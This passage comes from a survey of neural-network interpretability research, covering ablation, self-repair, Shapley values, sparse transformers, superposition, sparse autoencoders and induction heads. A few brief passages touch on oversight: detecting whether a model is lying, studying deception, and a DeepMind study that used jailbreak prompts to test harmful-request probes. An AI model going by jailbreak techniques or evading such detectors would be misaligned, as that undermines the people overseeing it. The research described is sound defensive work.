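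A unit's selectivity predicted very little about the damage from deleting it. In the digit network, the rank correlation between the two was 0.095, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. In the middle-sized network it was −0.428, so deleting more selective units tended to do less damage, though nearly all of this correlation came from the early layers. In the largest network, deleting selective units did no more damage than deleting others. The results were similar when the team replaced selectivity with a measure that also counts a unit's information about several classes.

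In the same study, Morcos and colleagues found that the networks that performed best on new pictures depended least on single units. They trained some networks on pictures with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, and these broke down sooner as units were removed than networks trained on correct labels. Among 200 networks of one design trained on the same correctly labelled pictures, the five that did best on unseen pictures withstood deletions better than the five that did worst. If this pattern is general, deleting a single neuron reveals least about networks that perform well on new data, which are the ones people most want to understand.

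The study's result applies to neurons that prefer one of the network's output classes. It does not show that neurons with clear meanings are unimportant in general. A curve detector's meaning is about as clear as any neuron's, but it would probably score close to 0 for class selectivity, since cats, cups and cars all have curves. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure selectivity for features.

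Two years later Morcos, by then at Facebook, and his colleague Matthew Leavitt changed the selectivity of neurons directly. Facebook AI's *Easy-to-interpret neurons may hinder learning in deep neural networks* (2020) describes how they added a term that rewarded or penalised selectivity to the quantity that training minimises, as the network learned to classify pictures. In one network, penalising selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2 per cent. When they rewarded it, the network quickly got worse. Networks with less selective neurons also coped better with blurred and noisy pictures, but were easier to fool with deliberately altered ones.

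Leavitt and Morcos conclude that if networks can recognise cats without cat neurons, researchers should not try to understand networks by focusing on cat neurons. This goes further than the experiment allows. An ordinary network may still rely on its cat neurons even if another network can be trained to work without them. Two networks can behave alike but work differently, as the models of the crab's stomach circuit did. The experiment does show that selective neurons are one solution among several, so researchers should not expect to find them in every network that performs well.

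### When the rest of the network makes up for the loss

All these deletion results assume that the damage from removing a part measures how much the part contributed. The assumption fails if other parts change what they do after the removal. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that this happens in a 7-billion-parameter language model. The effect is now called self-repair.

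In a language model of this type, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. The model uses the final total to give every possible next token a score, called a logit, and then turns the scores into probabilities. Because the total is a sum, researchers can calculate how much one layer adds to a particular token's score, which is called the layer's direct effect. Removing the layer should lower the score by at least that much, and by more if later layers were using its output.

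McGrath and colleagues removed layers one at a time while the model completed 1,209 factual statements, such as which sport a certain athlete plays. For most statements and layers, removing the layer lowered the score of the most likely token by less than the layer's direct contribution to that score. When they removed one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. Some late layers of ordinary neurons, which normally lower the score, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, the two changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. The model compensated in this way even though it had never been trained with dropout, a method that switches off random units during training and had been suggested as the cause.

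McGrath and colleagues argue that their finding affects how to read the DeepMind study, because networks may be more likely to withstand the loss of more important components. Some of the selective units that seemed not to matter could have had a backup. But McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers from a language model, whereas the DeepMind team deleted small units in image classifiers, so nobody has shown that backups are why those units seemed not to matter.

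Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect when they removed single attention heads, in models of several families and sizes and on general text. Part of it, possibly 30 per cent, required no other component to do anything new. Before it calculates the scores, the model divides the running total by a number S that is proportional to the total's size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number S′, and everything that is left grows a little. Rushing and Nanda give the resulting change in the score of the correct token as:

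change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a token has a score of 15, and one head contributes 0.5 of it. If removing the head makes S/S′ equal to 1.02, the score changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The score falls by less than the 0.5 the head contributed, even though no other component has compensated for the removal.

Researchers cannot correct for self-repair with a fixed percentage. Rushing and Nanda found that the amount of self-repair varied greatly from one token to the next for the same head, and that removing a head sometimes improved the prediction. The amount also depended on whether they replaced the head's output with zero, its average, or its output on some other text.

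Parts of an intact network also counteract one another. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what each layer adds to the running total with what the next layer adds. In five of seven families of language models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the two additions pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (1 means the same direction, 0 unrelated, and −1 opposite). If the two additions are equally large, a similarity of −0.2 means that the second layer cancels a fifth of what the first one added. When the researchers changed the strength of a layer's output, the next layer's correction changed to match.

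Patrawala and colleagues suggest that layers add candidate features and later layers remove the unsuitable ones. Even if that explanation is wrong, a neuron's output may represent something the network removes one layer later. The effect was absent in GPT-2, an older model that researchers have often used for small-scale work, so someone who studied only GPT-2 would have missed it.

### Sharing the credit between two neurons

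A network of two neurons illustrates the problem with deleting a single neuron. Suppose both neurons have an activation of 1, and the output is the larger of the two activations.

| Neurons still working | Output |
|---|---|
| Both | 1 |
| Only the first | 1 |
| Only the second | 1 |
| Neither | 0 |

Deleting either neuron alone doesn't change the output, so a researcher who deleted one neuron at a time would conclude that neither contributes to it, although between them they produce all of it.

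A standard remedy comes from game theory. In the 1950s the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide the winnings of a team among its members. Imagine the neurons joining the network one by one, in some order, and credit each with the change in output when it joins. A neuron's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. With n neurons there are n! orders, and the value of neuron i is:

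γᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [V(S with i) − V(S)]

The sum runs over all the orders in which the neurons can join. S is the set of neurons that joined before i, and V is the output, or the accuracy, of a network that has only the neurons in the brackets. The example has two orders, and in each, the neuron that joins first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing. Each neuron therefore has a Shapley value of ½.

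The Shapley values of the neurons add up to what the whole network achieves. Interchangeable neurons get the same value, and a neuron that never makes a difference gets zero. Shapley's rule is the only one that meets these three conditions and also makes a neuron's values for two tasks add up to its value for both together.

The Shapley value corrects the mistake, but it doesn't distinguish two neurons that back each other up from two that only work together. If the output were instead the smaller of the two activations, deleting either neuron would reduce it to 0. Whichever neuron was added second would get all the credit, so averaging over the two orders would again give each a value of ½.

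### From 19 neurons to 56 billion parameters

In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) applied both methods to a network that plays the video game Space Invaders. The network has 12 input neurons, a single hidden neuron, and 6 output neurons, one for each action. They produced it with an algorithm that imitates evolution. It averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human.

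Single deletions gave contradictory results. Deleting output neuron 0, which stands for doing nothing, along with all 11 of its connections did no harm. But one of those connections runs from the neuron back to itself, and cutting only that one did more damage than cutting any other connection.

Another of the 11 connections runs from an input to neuron 0 and excites it, while the loop inhibits it. Without the loop, neuron 0 becomes more active than the other outputs, and the player stands still and gets shot. If the exciting connection is also removed, neuron 0 stays quiet and the player recovers. Deleting the whole neuron removes both connections, so it did no harm. The same pattern occurs in animals and people, where a second brain injury can reverse the effect of a first.

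Fakhar and Hilgetag then estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders. By this measure, neuron 0 was the most important neuron, the loop had a high positive value, and the connection from the exciting input had a negative one. To tell apart the two arrangements in the previous examples, they also calculated an interaction score for pairs of connections. The score is the value of the pair as a single unit, minus the value of each connection when the other is missing. It is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for the larger of two activations, which indicates overlap, and 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 for the smaller, which indicates that the two connections work together. The loop and the connection from the exciting input had the highest positive score of any pair.

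It is less clear that neuron 0 should rank first. In a random order, about half of the other neurons are missing when a given neuron joins, so its Shapley value is an average over heavily damaged networks that nobody will use. Removing neuron 0 from the intact network made no difference, which is the relevant fact for someone who wants to know what the network needs in practice. The two methods measure different things, and explaining why they disagreed required looking at the actual connections.

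Others have used Shapley values on larger networks. *Neuron Shapley* (2020) applies them to find the neurons responsible for a network's mistakes, including predictions biased against minorities. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, began with digit-reading networks that have 200 hidden neurons. Removing the 40 neurons with the highest Shapley values reduced accuracy to the level of guessing in networks trained with a penalty on large weights, but only to about 50 per cent in networks trained without it. How much a network's accuracy depends on a few neurons is therefore partly a result of how it was trained.

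Dixit and colleagues then studied Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 56 billion parameters. Each of its 32 layers contains eight blocks of neurons called experts, and the model uses two of them for each token. The researchers estimated a Shapley value for each of the 256 experts on nine tasks in arithmetic, languages and capital cities. In one early layer, a single expert accounted for most of the layer's contribution to every task. Removing it lowered the average accuracy of 87.8 per cent by 16 per cent, while removing the other seven in that layer made no significant difference.

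They also tested the model on school mathematics problems, of which it normally solved about 65 per cent. Removing the 70 experts that contributed least to arithmetic lowered accuracy by 14 per cent. Removing a single top expert lowered it by about as much, and removing the top 40 left the model unable to solve any problems.

The Transmitter essay that defended toy models in neuroscience cites this sequence, from one hidden neuron to 56 billion parameters, as an example of the value of starting small. The method transferred to the larger study, but no finding about neurons did, because the units in that study were experts, each with more than a hundred million parameters. Knowing that an expert matters for arithmetic reveals very little about what happens inside it. Dixit and colleagues themselves note that Shapley values measure what a unit contributes but not how it does so.

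They chose such large units for a practical reason. A network of 19 neurons has about 524,000 possible combinations of deletions, so a researcher could try them all. For 256 experts, the number of combinations has 78 digits. Even with only 1,000 sampled orders, the calculation took almost nine days on one graphics processor. Doing the same for each neuron in a full-scale system would take far longer, and someone would still have to explain the resulting ranking.

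### Training networks to have readable parts

If ordinary neurons are poor units of analysis, one option is to train networks whose neurons are better ones. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero, and they gradually reduced the number they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remained. A neuron with few connections cannot easily spread its computation across many others or take part in many unrelated computations.

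The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every other part of the model was fixed at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well. Deleting just the few parts in a circuit severely damaged performance on the task. Together, these results are better evidence for separability than a deletion alone, because they show that the circuit was both sufficient and necessary for the task.

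One task is to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. An early layer produces two signals, one that is active for any quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the current position, which raises the score of the matching mark. The circuit has nine connections. Its main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model in total, so most of their connections play no part in this task.

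Another circuit detects whether a list in the code is nested inside another list. It marks every opening bracket, averages the marks over all the preceding text, and checks whether the average is above a threshold. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that the model would fail on long lists, because two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.02 among 100. The model did fail on long lists, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. This is one of the clearest examples of learning something about ordinary networks by studying one with simpler parts, though the dense models were also small.

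Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both in training and in use, and Gao and colleagues do not expect the method ever to produce a state-of-the-art system. They have not managed to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, thousands of times fewer than GPT-3 has. Some parts of the models have the same meaning throughout the training text, but others do not, and in harder tasks the model still spreads concepts over several parts that also have other functions. The researchers took about a day to explain each of three circuits, which they had chosen because they looked simple.

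Because sparse models cannot replace dense ones, Gao and colleagues tried to link the two by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate the activations of one into those of the other at each layer. They could then change a signal they understood in the sparse model and carry the change over to the dense model. When they gave the signal for double quotation marks the value it has for single ones, the dense model became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well. The researchers call these results preliminary. The tests show that the dense model contains something that corresponds to the signal, but not that it computes the signal in the same way.

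A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, but that this is not true of dense models, where one weight may take part in many circuits and do something different in each. The paper also counts the zeros as trivially interpretable. Most weights in a sparse model are zero, so this makes the overall fraction look large, and only the fraction for nonzero weights bears on separability.

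### If the parts are so clear, why not build with them?

Three years earlier, the AI researcher David Krueger had raised an objection that applies to successes like this. *Cars and Elephants* (Krueger, 2022) compares two ways of getting a safe vehicle. One can repair a car that does not run yet by adding parts one understands, or try to make a working elephant safe by studying its insides. The elephant stands for a trained network. Krueger argues that if the network's parts turn out to be simple and modular, we should also be more optimistic about building a system from such parts, and that building may be better than taking apart. He doubts, however, that networks are so tractable.

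John Wentworth, who works on the theory of AI alignment, replied in the comments that nobody has a car to repair. He said the existing alternatives only look like cars, and that researchers study the elephant to learn the principles we still need to build an engine. Krueger answered that this makes interpretability harder too, because we would have to learn those principles from its tools. He added that most people in the field instead say they do this work to find out whether a model is doing something bad.

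Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, accepted part of the argument. He found it somewhat plausible that people should build a network from scratch if they understood it well enough to do so, but he thought they were unlikely to reach that level of understanding. He had in mind a weaker kind of success, in which researchers can trace any behaviour to a few pieces and understand how those pieces produce it. Even then, he expected that people would be unable to work out which pieces to make and how to connect them, and that training would do this much more easily. Krueger replied that it is not obvious which direction is easier, since training does not give researchers the circuits either, and that trying both is probably best.

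The sparse models partly support each side. They fit Nanda's picture because training found the circuits and people explained them afterwards. But the circuits so far do things that programmers can already do better. Matching quotation marks takes a few lines of code, and a programmer tracking nested lists would count the brackets instead of averaging them, which avoids the mistake on long lists. Another commenter complained in 2022 that nobody had yet fully recovered an algorithm from a large network that would not have been easier to write by hand, and these circuits do not change that. Krueger's argument also assumes that a readable system would stay competitive, but sparse models are not competitive because they need 100 to 1,000 times the computation.

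Ryan Greenblatt, then at the research group Redwood Research, also replied that we can get some evidence of whether a model is lying without understanding everything it does, such as how it chooses between "is" and "was". Gao and colleagues similarly suggest training bridged sparse models only on narrow, important behaviours such as deception or refusal. This would greatly reduce the work, but like Greenblatt's argument, it assumes that these behaviours can be separated from the rest of what the model does. Krueger thinks we probably would have to understand the choice between "is" and "was" as well. Self-repair gives his caution some support, because a component that adds little to a behaviour in ordinary use may add much more after researchers remove the part that seemed responsible for it.

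## Several features in one neuron, from a toy network to a large model

Language models store information about people whose names appear less than once in a million tokens of training text. Reserving a neuron for each person would be wasteful, since each neuron would be inactive nearly all the time. Superposition would avoid this waste by having features share neurons, though one feature would occasionally be mistaken for another.

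In 2022, a group mostly at Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, demonstrated superposition in a toy model. Less than two years later, Anthropic applied a method that grew out of that work to a model it was selling.

### Two features and one neuron

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to pass a list of numbers through a narrow layer and then restore the list. Each number stands for a feature. It is often zero, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Because the researchers made up the data, they knew exactly what the features were, which nobody knows for a language model. The network computes:

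h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x is the list of n features and h is the list of m hidden values, with m smaller than n. W is a table of weights with one column per feature, and each column is the direction that represents its feature in the hidden layer. Wᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, so the network reads each feature back along the direction it used to store it. Adding the biases b to Wᵀh and applying ReLU gives x′, the network's reconstruction of x. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared difference between x and x′, weighting errors on important features more heavily. The hidden values do not go through a ReLU, so the hidden units are simpler than ordinary neurons.

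Suppose a network has two features and one hidden neuron, and each feature is either on (1) or off (0). If W = (1, −1) and b = 0, then h = x₁ − x₂.

| Features | Hidden value | Before ReLU | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | −1 | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 2 |

The network restores either feature perfectly when it occurs alone, but when both occur together they cancel and the network loses both, giving an error of 2. If each feature is on with probability p, independently of the other, both are on with probability p², so the expected error is 2p². The neuron could instead represent only the first feature, with W = (1, 0). The error would then be 1 whenever the second feature is on, so the expected error would be p. Sharing the neuron therefore gives a lower expected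 error when p is below one half. For features that are on 1 per cent of the time, the expected error is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01 without it, a fiftyfold difference.

Sharing works only because of the ReLU. Without it, the network would restore (1, 0) as (1, −1), an error of 1. The expected error would be 2p(1 − p) + 2p² = 2p, which is twice the expected error from ignoring a feature, however rare the features are. Linear networks in general never gain from representing more features than they have dimensions.

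The threshold of one half is specific to this simplified case. In the actual experiments, an active feature could take any value between 0 and 1, and the features differed in importance. Differences in importance alone change the threshold. If errors on the second feature count only a tenth as much, sharing gives a loss of 1.1p² and ignoring the second feature gives a loss of 0.1p, so sharing is better only when p is below about 0.09.

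### What sparsity does, and the shapes it produces

Elhage and colleagues gave one network 20 features of decreasing importance and 5 hidden dimensions. When every feature was always active, the network kept the five most important and ignored the rest. As the features became sparser (active less often), the network stored more of them. The less important features were the first to share dimensions, in pairs that pointed in opposite directions.

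Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one hidden dimension, varying how often the features were active and how important the second one was. Depending on these settings, the network ignored the second feature, stored it in the same dimension as the first, or used the dimension for the second feature alone, with sharp boundaries between these outcomes. The researchers found this hopeful because it suggests that superposition can disappear altogether under the right conditions rather than merely fade.

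The most surprising results were geometric. With 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions, the directions arranged themselves in regular shapes. To describe these, the researchers worked out what fraction of a dimension each feature gets:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Wᵢ is the direction for feature i, ‖Wᵢ‖ is its length, and Ŵᵢ is the same direction scaled to length 1. The sum runs over all the features, including i itself, and measures how much they overlap with that direction. Suppose three features lie in a plane, with directions of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another. Each pair has a dot product of −½, so each feature gets 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔ of a dimension. Each feature gets ½ in a pair of opposite directions, ⅖ in a pentagon and ¾ in a tetrahedron. In the trained networks, the features clustered at these values instead of spreading evenly between 0 and 1.

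The shapes depend on the setting. When the researchers made one of five features in a pentagon rarer than the others, the pentagon stretched and then collapsed into two opposite pairs, with the rare feature dropped. If some features tended to occur together, the network put them at right angles if possible and otherwise side by side. Redwood Research repeated several of the experiments and found that the boundaries between storing, sharing and ignoring a feature looked quite different with activation functions other than ReLU.

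A further experiment used neurons closer to ordinary ones, with a ReLU on each of the 40 in the hidden layer. The network had to calculate the absolute values of 100 numbers. Each number normally takes two neurons, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so 40 neurons would be enough for only 20 numbers. When the inputs were sparse, the network handled more than 20 by using the same neurons for several numbers. Many neurons had a large weight for one main feature and smaller weights for others, like the imaginary cat neuron that also responded weakly to carpets.

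### Finding features after training

If features share neurons, researchers can either train a network in which they don't or find the directions that represent the features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt at the first approach, using networks in which very few neurons, even only one, could be active at a time. This removed superposition, but individual neurons still responded to unrelated things.

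They explain why with another toy example. Exactly one of four equally common features is present at a time, and each has a different correct next token. The network has one neuron, which is either on or off. The loss is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability that the network gives to the correct token. If the neuron responds only to feature A, the network gets A right with certainty and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, so the loss is ¾ × ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings even though there is no superposition, so a neuron with several meanings is not proof of superposition. This matters because Elhage and colleagues' main evidence that their toy model was relevant to real networks was that it agreed with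 the neurons with several meanings found there.

The second approach is to leave the network unchanged and look for the directions after training. Anthropic does this with a sparse autoencoder, a separate small network that researchers train on the activations of the network they are studying.

They first run the original network on a large amount of text and record the activations of one layer for each token. The autoencoder takes each record x and calculates a longer list of numbers:

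f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

Wₑ, bₑ and b_d are weights and biases that the autoencoder learns. Each entry of f is the activation of one unit of the autoencoder, which many researchers call a latent. Anthropic calls these units features, but whether a latent matches a feature of the original network is the point at issue. From the latents, the autoencoder reconstructs the original activations:

x̂ = b_d + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_F d_F

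Each latent has a direction d, and together these directions form the dictionary. Training adjusts the weights, biases and directions to minimise the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total activation of the latents:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_F)

The constant λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty, which pushes the autoencoder to reconstruct each record from only a few active latents. Without the penalty, there would be endless ways to write the same activations, because there are more directions than neurons.

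Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations of 3 and 4, and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could use the first two with strengths 3 and 4, at a penalty of 7λ, or the third with strength 5, at a penalty of 5λ. Both reconstruct the activations exactly, so training favours the single latent. The single latent is correct if the network represents one feature in that direction. But if the first neuron represents "red" and the second "triangle", and the two often occur together, the same penalty favours learning a "red triangle" feature that the network doesn't represent.

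After training, researchers read the texts that activate each latent, guess what it represents, and test the guess by changing its activation and observing the network's output. Training never used that output, so the test is a separate check.

The first test of the method also used toy data. In a comment published with the 2022 paper, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the research company Conjecture report that they mixed a known set of made-up features and trained a sparse autoencoder on the result. The autoencoder recovered directions almost identical to the true ones. Their results on a small language model were inconclusive.

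### From one layer to Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken and colleagues made the method work on a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on eight billion records of the layer's activations and studied one dictionary of 4,096 latents in detail. Some latents had a clear, narrow meaning, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences, and did not correspond to any neuron.

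The researchers chose the dictionary's size of 4,096 latents, and they also trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072. The figure is therefore not a count of what the network represents, although people often summarise the result as 512 neurons containing more than 4,000 features. The researchers looked for a single measure of dictionary quality and found none that satisfied them.

Many people doubted that the method would work on a commercial model, which is far larger than a single-layer network. Eight months later Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model at the time. They recorded the residual stream halfway through the network and trained three autoencoders on it, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token.

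One latent responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It also responded to descriptions of the bridge in Japanese, Russian, Greek and other languages, and to photographs of it, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. When they fixed its activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Another latent responded to many kinds of programming error, such as a misspelt variable or a division by zero, but not to spelling mistakes in English. When the researchers turned this latent up, the model reported an error in correct code, and when they turned it far down, the model predicted the output that faulty code would have produced without the mistake.

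These interventions are strong evidence that the latents mean what the researchers said they mean, because the researchers based their predictions on texts that activated a latent and tested them on other texts. However, the Golden Gate test set the latent to an unnatural level, ten times its normal maximum, so it shows what the direction can cause, not how much the model uses it in ordinary operation. In a gentler test, the researchers gave the model the sentence "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels" and removed active latents one at a time. The two latents whose removal most reduced the model's preference for "sad" over "happy" represented a wish to be alone and sadness.

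The researchers had chosen those latents for their clear meanings. To test typical ones, Templeton and colleagues also compared 100 random latents with 100 random neurons. A larger Claude model explained each one and used the explanation to predict when it would be active. On average, the predictions were better for the latents. In a random sample of latents, 82 per cent had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in the preceding layers, so the autoencoder had not simply found the neurons again.

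### What the dictionaries left out

The reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. The unexplained remainder, up to 35 per cent, could be noise or could contain features that matter. In the largest dictionary, about 65 per cent of the latents were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, so only about 12 million latents were in use.

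The dictionaries were also incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, but the team found latents for only about 60 per cent of them. Whether a concept had its own latent depended largely on how often it appeared in the text. The researchers estimated that a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion live latents. The autoencoder can still represent a concept that lacks its own latent by combining others. For example, a latent for New York state and another for large cities that are not capitals could together pick out New York City. Searching the dictionary for a dangerous concept and finding nothing is therefore only weak evidence that the model lacks it.

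Besides filling gaps, larger dictionaries split features into more specific ones. A single San Francisco latent in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Bricken and colleagues had already named this feature splitting. A network might well represent both a city and its districts, so splitting need not be an error. But if the parts change whenever someone trains a larger dictionary, researchers can't treat them as the fixed set of elements that the comparison with a periodic table suggests.

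*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) casts more doubt on the explained variance. It reports tests of the method on made-up data whose true features were known. In the conference version, three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, although they explained about 71 per cent of the variance. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well with mostly the wrong directions, and the near-perfect recovery at Conjecture depended on the particular toy data or autoencoder. The result does not show that the Claude dictionaries were equally poor, since real activations may be easier or harder to take apart.

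### A practical test at Google DeepMind

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who had worked extensively on sparse autoencoders, published negative results about them. They reasoned that a tool that would one day explain whole models should already help with some practical task. They chose the task of detecting harmful requests from users and tested it on the nine-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2.

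For comparison, the team used a linear probe, which classifies a request by a weighted sum of the activations. Researchers fit the weights to examples labelled harmful or harmless, whereas an autoencoder is trained without such labels. The team therefore expected the probe to do better on familiar kinds of prompt. They thought the latents might do better on new kinds, because a few meaningful latents would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the examples.

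To test this, the team trained both methods on some datasets and jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to comply with harmful requests) and tested them on others. They added harmless prompts that look harmful to the test, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. The linear probe scored above 0.999 on the new prompts, where 1 means ranking every harmful prompt above every harmless one. No single latent fit even the training examples well. About 20 latents together did, but they did worse than the probe on the new prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

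A related experiment shows that the part of the activations the autoencoder fails to reconstruct matters. The team fitted a linear probe to the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original activations. The probe's score dropped by only 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The reconstructions had lost information that the probe needed for unfamiliar prompts, and a test on familiar prompts would hardly have revealed the loss.

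Smith and colleagues could not tell whether the autoencoder had failed to learn a concept that the model represents, or whether "harmful intent" is a loose mixture of many concepts rather than a single feature. If it is a mixture, the toy model's picture of features could still be correct, and the autoencoder could be working as intended. But the autoencoder would still have missed a property that people want to detect.

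The latents did help in one respect, by exposing a flaw in the data. A latent that responded to question marks was among the best at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones, which led the team to notice that only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected the data before the main comparison, which helped the linear probe too.

### Where the method stands in late 2026

After these results, the DeepMind team deprioritized basic research on sparse autoencoders but kept the method as a tool. Other groups had similar experiences. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simpler methods could match sparse autoencoders even at spotting accidental patterns in data. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they write that early results repeatedly looked promising, but the advantage of sparse autoencoders disappeared once they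 found a strong enough method to compare with.

In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2026), Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that the method may be less effective for acting on concepts researchers already have in mind, but is especially good at revealing new ones. This could reconcile the method's successes and failures, and it fits the DeepMind study. The team wanted to detect harmful intent and had labelled examples, so a probe was the better tool, but nobody had thought to look for question marks. The results of Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that the advantage in discovery is smaller than it looks, at least for problems in datasets. So in late 2026 the method is useful for exploring a model, but simpler methods can achieve most of its practical results. It has not produced a complete list of the features in a large model.

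Researchers still use toy models to study problems that superposition causes. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) examine connections that exist only because features share space. In the network with two features, the stored weights connect each feature to the other's output with a strength of −1, although the two are unrelated. In a large model, anyone reading the connections between features would have to separate the meaningful ones from side effects like this. Olah, Turner and Conerly consider this a central obstacle to explaining how a model works in general, beyond its response to one example.

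### How much of the toy model carried over

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues thought that superposition, and the mix of neurons with one meaning and neurons with several, would probably generalize to real networks. They were much less certain that the geometry would.

The first part of the forecast looks right, but the autoencoders provide weaker evidence for it than their millions of latents suggest. An autoencoder's designers choose how many directions it produces, and splitting can turn one feature into eleven, so the number of latents doesn't show whether a layer has more features than dimensions. The interventions on Claude 3 Sonnet are better evidence, but they show only that the model contains meaningful directions that are not neurons. It is plausible that the layer has more of these directions than dimensions, given how many rare things the model has learned, but nobody has counted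 them.

The research method ran on a model of commercial size and found things there that researchers could check. Toy data had shown that a sparse autoencoder can recover features under favourable conditions, but neither Anthropic nor DeepMind had a list of true features to test whether a language model provides those conditions. The method's accuracy on toy data therefore could not be assumed to carry over. Like success on the simulated chip, success on toy data was only a reason to try the method on something larger.

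The detailed geometry has the least support. The pentagons and tetrahedra appeared when features were equally common, equally important and independent of one another, which is not true of the things people write about. In Claude 3 Sonnet, directions with related meanings lie close together. The nearest neighbours of the Golden Gate Bridge direction include those for Alcatraz and the Presidio, a park beside the bridge, while those for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are further away. The toy networks similarly placed features close together when they tended to occur together and there was no room to put them at right angles. Even this resemblance is uncertain, because an autoencoder that splits one feature into several will also produce a cluster of neighbours with related meanings.

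## Induction heads, from two-layer models to large ones

Researchers who argue that small networks can explain large ones most often cite the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated text. If "Dursley" followed "Mrs" earlier on a page, the head makes "Dursley" more likely after the next "Mrs". A group at Anthropic found such heads in a two-layer language model, and later in models thousands of times larger.

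People use the example to support two claims. The first is that the same component appears in large models. The second is that it accounts for a large model's ability to learn in context, that is, to use the text of the prompt to predict better without any change to the weights. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger.

### Where a head looks and what it copies

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, made attention heads easier to analyse by splitting each one into two operations. Every token has its own residual stream, or running total. From this total, a head calculates three lists of numbers: a query q, a key k and a value v. To decide how much attention token i gives to token j, it compares the query of i with the key of j:

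share = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ)

The sum runs over token i and all the tokens before it. The dot product is large when a query and a key match, and the exponentials give most of the attention to the best match. (Real models also divide the dot products by a constant.) The head then multiplies each value by its share of the attention, adds these up, multiplies the sum by another table of weights, and adds the result to token i's total.

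The queries and keys determine where the head looks, and the values and output weights determine what it copies from there. Once the attention shares are known, everything else the head does is multiplication and addition. A researcher can record the shares in one run, hold them fixed in a second, and treat the model's scores for the next token as a weighted sum over the input tokens. This works only in a model without ordinary neurons, because their activation functions are not linear. Elhage and colleagues therefore studied models that contain only attention heads, and they ignored the rescaling step that causes part of self-repair.

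### What a single layer can do

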